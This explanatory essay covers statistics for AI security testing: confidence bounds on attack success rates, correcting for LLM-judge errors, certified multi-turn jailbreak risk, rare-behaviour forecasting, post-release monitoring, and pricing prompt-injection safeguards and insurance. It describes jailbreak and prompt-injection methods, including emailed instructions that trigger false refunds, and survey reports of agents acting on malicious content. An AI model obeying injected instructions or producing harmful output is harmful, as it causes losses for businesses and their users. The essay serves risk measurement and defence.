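An attack success rate calculated from tests or logs describes only the observed attempts. If 300 test attacks on an assistant all fail, the measured rate is 0%, but the true rate could still be above zero. An upper confidence bound puts a ceiling on the true rate, using a method that sets that ceiling too low no more than a stated percentage of the time, usually 5%.

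### How a sample becomes a bound

Count a trial as a failure if the assistant does something harmful, and suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of failure, independently of the others. The probability of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 2%, a tester would see 300 clean trials only 0.2% of the time. If p were 0.5%, it would happen 22% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

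(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below this bound also depends on how secure the assistant seemed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

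The same formula gives the number of trials needed for a chosen bound. A bound of 1 in 100,000 requires 299,572 clean trials. Suppose the retailer's assistant now handles a million requests a month, and the trials are a random sample of them.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Monthly failures the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
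| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If the 300 trials were all attacks, the 1% bound would apply to each attack instead of each request. If 200 of the million requests were attacks, the bound would allow an average of two successful attacks a month. A bound is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states what the trials were drawn from.

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. Each failure raises the bound, and one failure in 300 trials gives about 1.6%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a method that approves only model set-ups whose error risk it can bound. Three versions of the method each produced one violation, among 261, 361 and 409 approvals, giving 95% upper limits of 2.1%, 1.5% and 1.4%. These limits are slightly higher than the one-sided formula would give because they come from two-sided intervals, which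 allow 2.5% error at each end.

Some developers' tests recorded no successful attacks but still can't rule out failure rates above 1%. Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5 with safeguards had no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% even if the scenarios were a random sample of the ones that matter. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, where all 200 attempts failed.

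Dependence between trials weakens a bound further. If the retailer's 300 attacks are ten ideas, each worded 30 ways, and the wording never affects the result, the retailer has effectively run ten trials and the bound is 26%.

Testing many versions of a system also requires more trials. If the retailer tries 20 configurations and announces whichever passes, there are 20 chances for an unsafe one to pass by luck. *C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for bounding the risk of a model with guardrails, divides the permitted chance of error among the configurations. If a 5% chance is split equally among 20 configurations, each needs about 600 trials without a failure to establish a 1% bound, instead of 300.

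### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

These calculations assume that somebody can tell which trials failed. Testers often give that job to a language model, which makes mistakes. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it correctly passes. The observed failure rate combines real failures and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

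Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the steps above.

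Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 300 of the retailer's 10,000 test responses, or 3%. The corrected rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3%, which is roughly 128 real failures. The judge flagged about 103 of them, and the other 197 flags were false alarms. If the specificity were 0.97, false alarms alone would explain the 3%, and the corrected rate would be zero. At 0.96 the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible, so the estimates of the judge's accuracy don't fit the data.

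A difference of one percentage point in specificity therefore determines whether the retailer has a problem. To measure a specificity of 0.98 to within half a percentage point, the retailer would need people to check about 3,000 harmless responses.

Researchers often have only a small labelled sample for measuring a judge's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of items from different peer reviewers were similar. In the calibration sample, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gave a specificity of 0.968 and a false alarm rate of 3.2%. The researchers corrected the share of pairs judged similar for these errors, setting it to zero whenever it was below 3.2%. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. To account for this uncertainty,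 the researchers recalculated the result 10,000 times with randomly varied values for the judge's accuracy. Each time, they also resampled whole papers instead of single pairs, because pairs from the same paper are not independent.

A weak judge makes the correction unstable. The formula divides any error in the estimated specificity by its denominator, which is 0.78 in the retailer's case, so a one-point error moves the corrected estimate by about 1.3 points. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60, the denominator is 0.20, and the same error moves the estimate by roughly five points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that if testers calibrate a judge once and use the result for two models, but the judge errs more often on one model's answers, the correction can create a false difference between the models.

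The upper bound must also account for missed failures when a judge flags none. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.24%, compared with 0.99% for a judge that catches every failure.

### Testing a safety claim with an imperfect judge

A corrected failure rate is still only an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a pass-or-fail test. The test starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the failure rate is at or above a tolerance α chosen by the user. The system passes only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. The procedure is designed to pass an unsafe system at most 5% of the time.

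The test uses two samples. People label a small calibration set, which the judge also labels, so testers can estimate its sensitivity and specificity. The judge alone labels a much larger set. A system whose true failure rate is exactly α would have an expected observed rate of

α′ = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × α

The system passes if the judge's observed rate is below α′ by a safety margin. For a 5% error rate, the margin is 1.645 × √(A + B + C), where

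- A = α′ × (1 − α′) ÷ number of responses labelled by the judge alone
- B = α² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of known failures
- C = (1 − α)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of known harmless responses

A reflects chance in the large sample, and B and C reflect uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the retailer's staff label 1,015 responses and find 15 failures. The judge flags 12 of the failures and 20 of the 1,000 harmless responses, so its sensitivity and specificity are again 0.80 and 0.98. It also flags 3% of a further 10,000 responses. For a tolerance of 3%, the passing threshold is 3.4%, so the assistant passes. For a tolerance of 2%, the threshold is 2.7%, so the assistant does not pass, although the corrected estimate of its failure rate is only 1.3%.

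In this example the retailer would do better to ignore the judge. Fifteen failures in 1,015 human-labelled responses give a 95% upper bound of about 2.3%, which is tighter than any bound the judge's 10,000 labels can support at that accuracy. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge helps. It is hard to meet when failures are rare, because false alarms then outnumber correct ones. For the 2% tolerance, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.5% before its labels helped.

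Feng and colleagues tried the test on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of replies from an older model, Alpaca-7B. The test kept wrongful passes near the 5% target and, with an accurate judge, passed safe systems more often than a test using human labels alone. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better still. It uses the judge's labels to make a human-labelled estimate more precise, without modelling the judge's errors. Neither method matched an ideal test in which the judge's accuracy is known exactly. The main simulation used 100 human labels and a tolerated failure rate of 25%, far above the rates that matter in security.

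The guarantee is also looser than the abstract's claim to control wrongful passes in finite samples. The theorem limits them to 5% plus a remainder of unstated size, which shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes. With 15 known failures, the remainder may not be small. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare or the calibration set is tiny, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for those cases.

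A judge can be consistent but inaccurate, so testers can't replace expensive human labels with consistency checks. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had four small models judge 49 example responses against rules on matters such as privacy, transparency and prompt injection. One of them, mistral:7b, gave reasons that matched its verdicts 92.7% of the time, and its overall accuracy stayed the same when Dussert reordered the questions. But it answered the yes-or-no questions correctly only 51.5% of the time.

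Another judge, phi4-mini, was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy on privacy fell by 25 percentage points under one reordering. A sensitivity measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another. Dussert estimates a margin of error of about ±30 percentage points for each topic because each has only nine or ten cases. The study is therefore better evidence that consistent judges can be wrong than of how often they are wrong.

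### Bounds on harmful conversations

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) applies confidence bounds to attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Its framework, C3LLM, generates attack conversations through a random process instead of using a fixed list.

For each of 68 harmful goals, 28 chemical or biological and 40 in cybercrime, they used language models to write 100 related but milder questions. They linked two questions if a similarity score between them fell from 0.4 to 0.8, which connects related questions but not near-duplicates. A conversation is a sequence of five questions, drawn in one of four ways:

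- Pick questions at random, adding a jailbreak to each with a probability of 20%.
- Follow links from question to question.
- Follow links, but end on a question close to the harmful goal.
- Adapt to the model, favouring questions closer to the goal after an answer and further from it after a refusal.

Each certificate is a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability that at least one reply in a random conversation reveals the harmful information. The interval is calculated separately for each goal and each method of drawing questions, from 50 conversations whose replies GPT-4o judged. The table shows the median interval across goals for the method that produced the highest results.

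| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 1.3% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1% to 33.7% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2% to 48.8% | 43.2% to 71.8% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4% to 82.1% | 65.2% to 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4% to 82.1% | 72.1% to 93.5% |

DeepSeek-R1's lower bound of 72.1% corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. The figure is a median over 40 cybercrime goals, so many individual goals had lower bounds below 72.1%. It applies only to conversations that this process would generate, not to cybercrime conversations in general. All six models are now well behind the frontier.

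The judge's errors matter most for the lowest rates in the table, and Wang and colleagues did not correct for them. If the judge, GPT-4o, wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one reply in 9.6% of harmless five-reply conversations. False alarms at that rate could easily explain the lowest intervals in the table, which correspond to one conversation in 50 judged harmful, but they could not explain 42 in 50.

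C3LLM found much more risk than sending the same questions one at a time. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound exceeded the single-question success rate by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 cases. It exceeded the success rate of a conventional test with fixed five-question conversations by that margin in only 22 cases. Most of the extra risk therefore came from using conversations, and a conventional multi-turn test would have revealed much of it, though without an interval.

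*Lumos* (2025) is a programming language that makes this kind of test easier to set up. The tester describes how to generate random prompts or conversations and states the confidence level and sample size. The software draws independent samples and calculates the bounds.

### Comparing whole distributions of responses

A failure rate reduces each response to pass or fail. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, keep more detail by running the same prompt many times, grouping responses with the same meaning, and recording the share in each group. They then change the prompt or add a safeguard and measure how much the shares change. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares, so it is 0 if no share changes and 1 if the two sets of responses have no groups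 in common.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino's demonstrations, published in October, involve classifying a borrower and naming the best music album, not attacks. In the album task, *The Dark Side of the Moon* made up 90% of answers at the least random setting. They treated that album as the undesirable outcome and added "I don't like The Dark Side of the Moon" to the prompt as a safeguard, after which it appeared in none of 50 runs. At two settings with more randomness, it still appeared 4% of the time. Zero appearances in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino caution that rare events may go unobserved.

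Total variation distance is a poor way to detect rare but serious failures. If false refunds rise from zero to 1 in 100,000 responses, the distance is 0.00001, while a harmless change in how the assistant greets customers could produce a distance near 1. The framework also calculates how much a safeguard reduces the share of undesirable responses, or their expected cost. This simpler calculation is more useful for security.

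An older method, from *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), compares models by their worst responses using second-order stochastic dominance, a concept from finance. Model A dominates model B if, for every percentage, the average score of A's worst responses up to that percentage is at least as high as B's. Suppose A always scores 7, while B scores 7.5 on 90% of responses and 0 on the rest. A dominates B even though B wins 90% of head-to-head comparisons. In the paper's rankings, Flan-T5, an early Google model, came sixth by average win rate but close to last by dominance. The method includes tests of statistical significance, but it doesn't bound how often any model fails, and it can't account for bad responses that don't appear in the sample.

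### Attackers do not sample at random

All these methods describe average behaviour over inputs drawn from some distribution, whereas an attacker looks for the input that works best. The 1% bound from 300 clean trials can therefore be correct even if the distribution of emails in the retailer's test includes a rare one that nearly always works.

C3LLM's results show how much the choice of distribution matters even without a clever attacker. On cybercrime, Claude Sonnet 4's median interval was 2.8% to 20.5% for random questions with jailbreaks, and 19.5% to 46.7% when the questions adapted to its refusals. Wang and colleagues reply that their framework can accommodate more sophisticated attackers, including a second language model that writes the messages, as long as the tester treats that model as part of the random process. It can, but the resulting bound applies only to that attacker. For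 example, a bound calculated from the human participants' attacks in Gray Swan's competition would not have applied to OpenAI's far more successful GPT-Red.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even small changes to the wording of a harmful request, not meant to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

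### Guarantees that cover every permitted input

One response to this objection is to prove that a property holds for every input within a limit, so that it doesn't matter which of those inputs the attacker picks. It is hard to choose a limit that real attackers will stay within. These proofs usually cover small changes to a given input, such as a few altered words or a small shift in the numbers that represent the text inside a model, but the retailer's attacker can write an entirely new paragraph.

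Guarantees also weaken over long conversations. If a proof guarantees a safe reply with a probability of at least 95% at each turn, multiplying the guarantees gives 60% after ten turns and 36% after 20. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) slows this decline by grouping similar stages of a conversation and tracking how the model's margin of safety changes from turn to turn, but its guarantee still covers only limited changes.

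*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) instead restricts the outputs by setting an upper limit on the probability that a model produces forbidden text outside its intended subject. This could stop the retailer's assistant from explaining how to make a weapon, which is unrelated to customer service, but it would not stop the refund attack, because issuing refunds is part of the assistant's job.

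### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Another approach aims to extract more information from trials in which no failure occurs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model's responses vary, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on a later attempt. Angell and colleagues measured how common this is by sending five small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most likely response, but 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

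Jones and colleagues estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on one attempt. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test set, transform them as −log(−log p), and fit a straight line against the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extend the line to predict the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of requests.

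Suppose the retailer finds that the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 1,000. A test that recorded only pass or fail would probably have found no failures. On a straight-line forecast, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log p by 0.75. The forecast probability is about 2% for the worst request in 100,000 and about 5% for the worst in a month of a million requests.

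Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts mostly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities.

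Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test that sampled full responses, three-quarters of the forecasts were correct about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

Estimating a small probability by repetition takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal calculations to make an unsafe version that misbehaves often, collect its harmful responses, and weight each by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If the unsafe version gives a particular response 1,000 times as often as the original, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples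 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a retailer that rents a model over the internet could not use it.

Forecasts extend a test's results to more requests of the same kind, but not to new kinds of attack. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and that adversaries don't adapt. Their forecasts have no confidence levels, so they are not bounds. They are most useful for estimating the failures that ordinary use will produce at large scale, and for identifying when a test that found no failures came close to finding one.

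### Monitoring after release

Live traffic includes whatever attackers are actually sending, which no test set is guaranteed to include. At a million requests a month, the retailer collects 300,000 in about nine days. If none causes a false refund, and its warehouse checks would have caught any that did, the retailer can bound the rate of false refunds at 1 in 100,000 for that period's mix of requests.

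Some harms, like a leaked address, leave no such record, so people would have to read the responses to find them. If staff check a random 10,000 of the month's million responses and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows for up to 300 failures that month.

Monitoring can also warn of failures before they happen. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real use and updating the forecast as that probability changes. The retailer could do this by rerunning a sample of logged emails many times on a copy of the assistant that cannot pay out money. But there is little evidence that automatic monitoring works in practice. Dussert built a system that suspends a model when its compliance scores fall, but has not validated it on production data.

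Past data with no failures also provides little evidence about a new attack. If a criminal group discovers an email that triggers false refunds on the tenth day, the bound from the previous nine days was correct for that period but no longer applies. The loss then depends on how quickly the retailer notices the false refunds and how much the assistant can pay out in the meantime.

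## Expected financial loss and the value of safeguards

A bound on the failure rate doesn't tell a company how much to spend on preventing failures. For that, the company needs an estimate of what the failures cost. The usual measure is expected loss:

Expected annual loss = loss events per year × average cost of each event

### How FAIR estimates a loss

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a method for estimating both parts of this formula. The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes it as a pair of standards. An analyst can calculate the number of loss events by multiplying the number of attacks by their success rate. The cost includes primary losses, such as stolen money, and secondary losses from other people's reactions, such as fines and lawsuits.

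Suppose a wholesaler has an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Attackers try to inject instructions 200 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs €50,000. The expected loss is 200 × 0.02 × €50,000, or €200,000 a year. A safeguard that costs €60,000 a year would cut the success rate to 0.5% and the expected loss to €50,000.

Net return = (loss avoided − cost of safeguard) ÷ cost of safeguard

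Net return = (€150,000 − €60,000) ÷ €60,000 = 1.5

The safeguard yields a net gain of €1.50 for every euro spent. But whether it is worth buying depends on the number of attacks, which no test can measure.

| Attempts per year | Expected loss without safeguard | Expected loss with safeguard | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | €20,000 | €5,000 | −0.75 |
| 200 | €200,000 | €50,000 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | €2,000,000 | €500,000 | 24 |

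The safeguard breaks even at 80 attempts a year. Its value depends as much on the loss from each successful attempt as on the number of attempts. If a cap limited each theft to €50, as at the retailer, the same safeguard would break even at 80,000 attempts a year.

The Open Group asks FAIR analysts to estimate each input as a range, with a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. There should be a 90% chance that the true value falls inside the range. To check this, analysts imagine choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000. They win the first if the true value falls inside the range, and the second if they spin a wheel that has a 90% chance of winning and it wins. An analyst who prefers the wheel has made the range too narrow. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each input, calculates the year's loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The wholesaler can use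 the resulting distribution to estimate, for example, the chance of losing more than €1 million in a year.

Ranges show the uncertainty, but the result still depends on which distribution the analyst uses. Suppose the wholesaler is 90% confident that it will face between 20 and 2,000 attempts. A lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, gives a median of 200 attempts but an average of about 530. The expected net return rises to 5.7, but there is a 26% chance of fewer than 80 attempts, too few for the safeguard to be worth its cost. With a triangular distribution that runs from 20 to 2,000 and peaks at 200, that chance is only 1%. The Open Group leaves the choice of distribution to the analyst.

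FAIR also assumes that its risk factors are independent. This is doubtful for prompt injection, because attackers copy what works. Suppose every attack fails in 49 years out of 50, and in the other year somebody finds wording that always works. The average success rate is still 2% and the expected loss is still €200,000 a year, but the wholesaler loses €10 million in a single year, which might bankrupt a company that could absorb €200,000 every year.

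### An experiment that priced three safeguards

In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) assigned monetary values to three safeguards by attacking a test system with and without each one. The system retrieved documents relevant to a question and passed them to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Its documents were 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers.

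The first safeguard was access control, simulated by making those records unavailable for retrieval. The second was redaction, in which Microsoft's Presidio software replaced names and numbers in retrieved documents before the documents reached the model. The third, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, checked each finished reply against a set of rules.

Garak, an automated tool that sends attack prompts and scores the replies, ran five kinds of attack. Moulton and colleagues then assigned each kind a range of losses, citing IBM's 2024 report on the cost of data breaches.

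| Attack | Assumed loss: minimum, most likely, maximum | No safeguard | Access control | Redaction | NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting personal data | $5,000, $50,000, $500,000 | 50 of 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved text | $1,000, $20,000, $200,000 | 160 of 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Instructions in the prompt | $1,000, $10,000, $150,000 | 500 of 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
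| Making the model repeat the attacker's text | $100, $1,000, $10,000 | 138 of 180 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Prompts written by a second model | $500, $5,000, $100,000 | 1 of 25 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total expected loss** | | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
| **Return on control** | | | 9.83 | 5.97 | 0.05 |

To turn the counts into probabilities, they used Laplace's rule of succession:

Probability of success = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

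The rule prevents a short test from producing a probability of zero. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the estimate is 1.9%. The rule also makes the remaining expected loss depend on the number of attacks tried. With redaction in place, the expected loss from personal data leaks is about $3,700 after 50 failed attacks, but would have been about $370 after 500.

A simulation was then run 10,000 times, randomly determining whether each attack succeeded and, if it did, drawing a loss from a triangular distribution. The expected losses can also be calculated directly. For personal data, the mean of the distribution is a third of the sum of its minimum, most likely and maximum values, or $185,000. Multiplying this by the 98% probability of success gives about $181,000, which matches the simulation's result. The simulation is more useful for estimating the probability that the loss exceeds a given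 amount.

Moulton and colleagues define return on control as the reduction in expected loss divided by the safeguard's cost, which they set at $30,000 a year for each of the three safeguards. This is a gross return, so a safeguard breaks even at 1. Subtracting 1 gives net returns of 8.83 for access control, 4.97 for redaction and −0.95 for NeMo, a loss of 95 cents for every dollar spent on NeMo.

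Even NeMo's gross return of 0.05, based on a reported saving of $1,456, comes from random variation between simulations. For four of the five kinds of attack, as many attacks succeeded with NeMo as without protection, and for the fifth slightly more did, so the expected loss should have risen by about $100.

The result for access control is also hard to interpret. Blocking retrieval of the records stops the system from leaking them, but it's unclear why it would reduce the number of successful prompt injections from 500 to 0. Moulton and colleagues write in their results that the safeguard also refuses or rewrites unauthorised requests, but in their methods they describe only blocking the records. Without the gains against prompt injection, access control would have a gross return of about 5.9, almost the same as redaction. Moulton and colleagues also did not measure how much legitimate work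 each safeguard prevented.

The success counts are the only measured inputs to these returns; the loss ranges and the $30,000 cost are assumptions. Moulton and colleagues used the same cost for each safeguard so that the returns would differ only in loss avoided. This is reasonable for comparing effectiveness, but it makes the returns of little use for judging value for money.

The calculation doesn't include attack frequency. The expected loss covers one attack of each kind, while the cost of safeguards covers a year, so the returns hold only for a company that faces exactly one attack of each kind every year. If the company faced each kind once in 20 years, it would lose about half of what it spent on access control.

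The success counts also come from a very weak model and a fixed set of attacks. If each attack had succeeded 2% of the time without safeguards, the total expected loss would have been about $7,000. Even a perfect safeguard would then have returned less than a quarter of its $30,000 cost.

### Comparing defences along an attack path

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) compares defences without estimating financial losses. Its framework covers a planned healthcare assistant that retrieves patient records and calls outside tools. The three attacker goals it includes are interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and cutting off access to them.

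For each goal they draw an attack-defence tree, a diagram of the steps that lead to the goal and the defences that could block each step. Each path has preconditions, such as hijacking a doctor's account, followed by an execution step, such as injecting a prompt. They score the steps with the exploitability formula from version 3.1 of CVSS:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

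Nagaraja and Bahsi take the ratings for each step from a published software flaw that resembles it. If an attacker can choose between several steps, the path gets the highest exploitability among them, because the attacker will pick the easiest. If an attacker needs every step, the path gets the lowest. They then add an impact score for the goal.

For prompt injection, the easiest precondition is taking over a user's computer, which scores 3.89. The injection step also scores 3.89, so the path does too. Adding 3.60 for impact and rounding up gives 7.5, which is High. The paper then recalculates the score with four sets of defences and gives each defence a cost level from 1 (a minor configuration change) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

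| Defences | Exploitability | Final score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Tie sessions to approved devices | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden every precondition | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Filter and separate text in prompts | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden every precondition and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

CVSS-based values are ordinal, so they can support only part of this arithmetic. Taking the highest or lowest of several scores is valid, but subtracting scores or dividing a reduction by its cost is not. Hardening every precondition lowers the exploitability score by 58%, but there is no evidence that successful attacks would fall by 58%, so the wholesaler could not use that percentage to calculate expected loss.

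The cost levels are also ordinal, and they apply to individual defences rather than to the total cost of a set. Hardening every precondition is rated 2–3, even though it includes tying sessions to devices, which is rated 3 on its own. A company with a fixed budget would need actual prices to choose between the two.

Taking the lowest score also hides the value of layered defences. In the table, human approval adds nothing once the preconditions are hard to meet. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage because it helps a company avoid paying twice for the same protection. But if an attacker has a 10% chance of getting in and then a 10% chance of a successful injection, halving either chance halves the overall risk. The lowest-score rule is right only if anyone who can manage the harder step can always manage the easier one.

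Another rule can make a system look safer when attackers gain an option. The execution step takes the attack complexity shared by most of its preconditions, and a tie counts as High. If a system has one easy way in and its owner adds a difficult one, the tie lowers the execution step's exploitability from 3.89 to 2.22. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this treatment of ties conservative, but it is the less cautious choice because higher complexity lowers the score.

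Of the 15 attack paths in their tables, 13 score 7.5. They attribute this to their focus on serious attacks that are easy to carry out over a network, and argue that the trees still show where each path is weak. This is a good defence of the trees, which would be useful even without scores. For example, an engineer at the retailer could see from a tree that stronger logins would not prevent the refund attack, because the attacker only has to send an email.

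### What studies of cyber losses have found

Research on conventional cyber risk shows how hard it is to estimate what a safeguard is worth, even with data on real incidents. *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) reviewed this research and found that simple comparisons can make security look harmful, because organisations that spent more on security or installed more updates suffered more break-ins. A likely reason is that organisations that attract more attackers, such as banks, also spend more on security.

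When studies accounted for threat and exposure, security became an important factor in explaining which organisations suffered break-ins, especially in studies that used several indicators of security. This is encouraging for measuring the value of language model safeguards, but comparing companies with and without a safeguard requires data on how often attackers target each company.

Researchers disagree about whether conventional incidents are becoming more frequent. Woods and Böhme describe the supposed rise in data breaches as contested. In *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) used three large databases, corrected for late reporting, and found that malicious incidents had grown exponentially over two decades. If the trend is still disputed after 20 years of records, a company's guess about how often its new AI agent will be attacked should have a very wide range.

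### Insurance claims and policy terms

Insurers have the best records of what incidents cost. The insurer At-Bay drew on more than 100,000 policy years of claims for its 2026 report, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (2026). The average claim cost $221,000, and the average theft through financial fraud was $285,000. No comparable records exist for attacks on language models. Resilience (2026), another cyber insurer, recorded no losses from prompt injection, model exploitation or misuse of AI agents in the first half of 2026.

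This is evidence that such attacks don't yet cause large insured losses, but it doesn't show that the expected loss is small. Ransomware made up 5.8% of Resilience's claims and 73% of its losses, so the average ransomware claim cost about 44 times as much as the average of the rest. When losses are this uneven, a few months without a large loss are weak evidence about the long-run average. To use the zero count to bound the frequency of attacks, we would also need to know how many of the insured companies had agents that attackers could profitably target.

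Insurers may also be missing some AI losses. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Allianz Commercial found confirmed AI losses to be relatively low but often underreported. Many appear as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, and most insurers are not yet set up to track AI's role in them.

A survey suggests that incidents are much more common than claims. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 77% of 501 US technology and security managers surveyed in September said an AI agent at their company had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year. This definition of an incident is broad, and IRONSCALES, which commissioned the survey, sells email security. Frequent incidents are compatible with few claims because an agent can follow a bad instruction without causing a loss,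 and a retailer would be unlikely to file a claim over $50 refunds.

Policy terms reflect insurers' uncertainty about AI losses. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read insurers' regulatory filings and found that most insurers neither explicitly cover nor exclude these losses. But exclusions are spreading. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) reports that a review found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force.

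These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover harms to other people. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* lists the harms as bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Money stolen through the wholesaler's agent would more likely come under its cyber or crime policy. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) notes that many AI losses still fall within traditional cover, though this may change when a policy is renewed.

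Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes some policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems the customer cannot explain. A company that switches to a newer model would therefore have to check that its cover still applies.

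Insurers have a reason to estimate expected loss accurately, because they lose money if they set premiums too low. But Hindustan Times reports that they often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely errors are, since they have little loss history. A premium set this way is not a fully independent estimate of expected loss, because it depends on the same kind of evidence as the company's own tests.

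Insurers also face correlated losses, on a larger scale. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. But a failure in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and an average based on separate incidents would not reflect that risk.

### When a rough estimate is good enough

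Defenders of quantification reply that companies have to make spending decisions anyway. A manager who rejects the €60,000 safeguard implicitly assumes that attacks are rare or cause small losses, and writing the assumption down lets colleagues challenge it. The Open Group accepts that every model is wrong to some degree, and tells analysts to prefer a wide range that contains the true value over a precise figure that is probably wrong.
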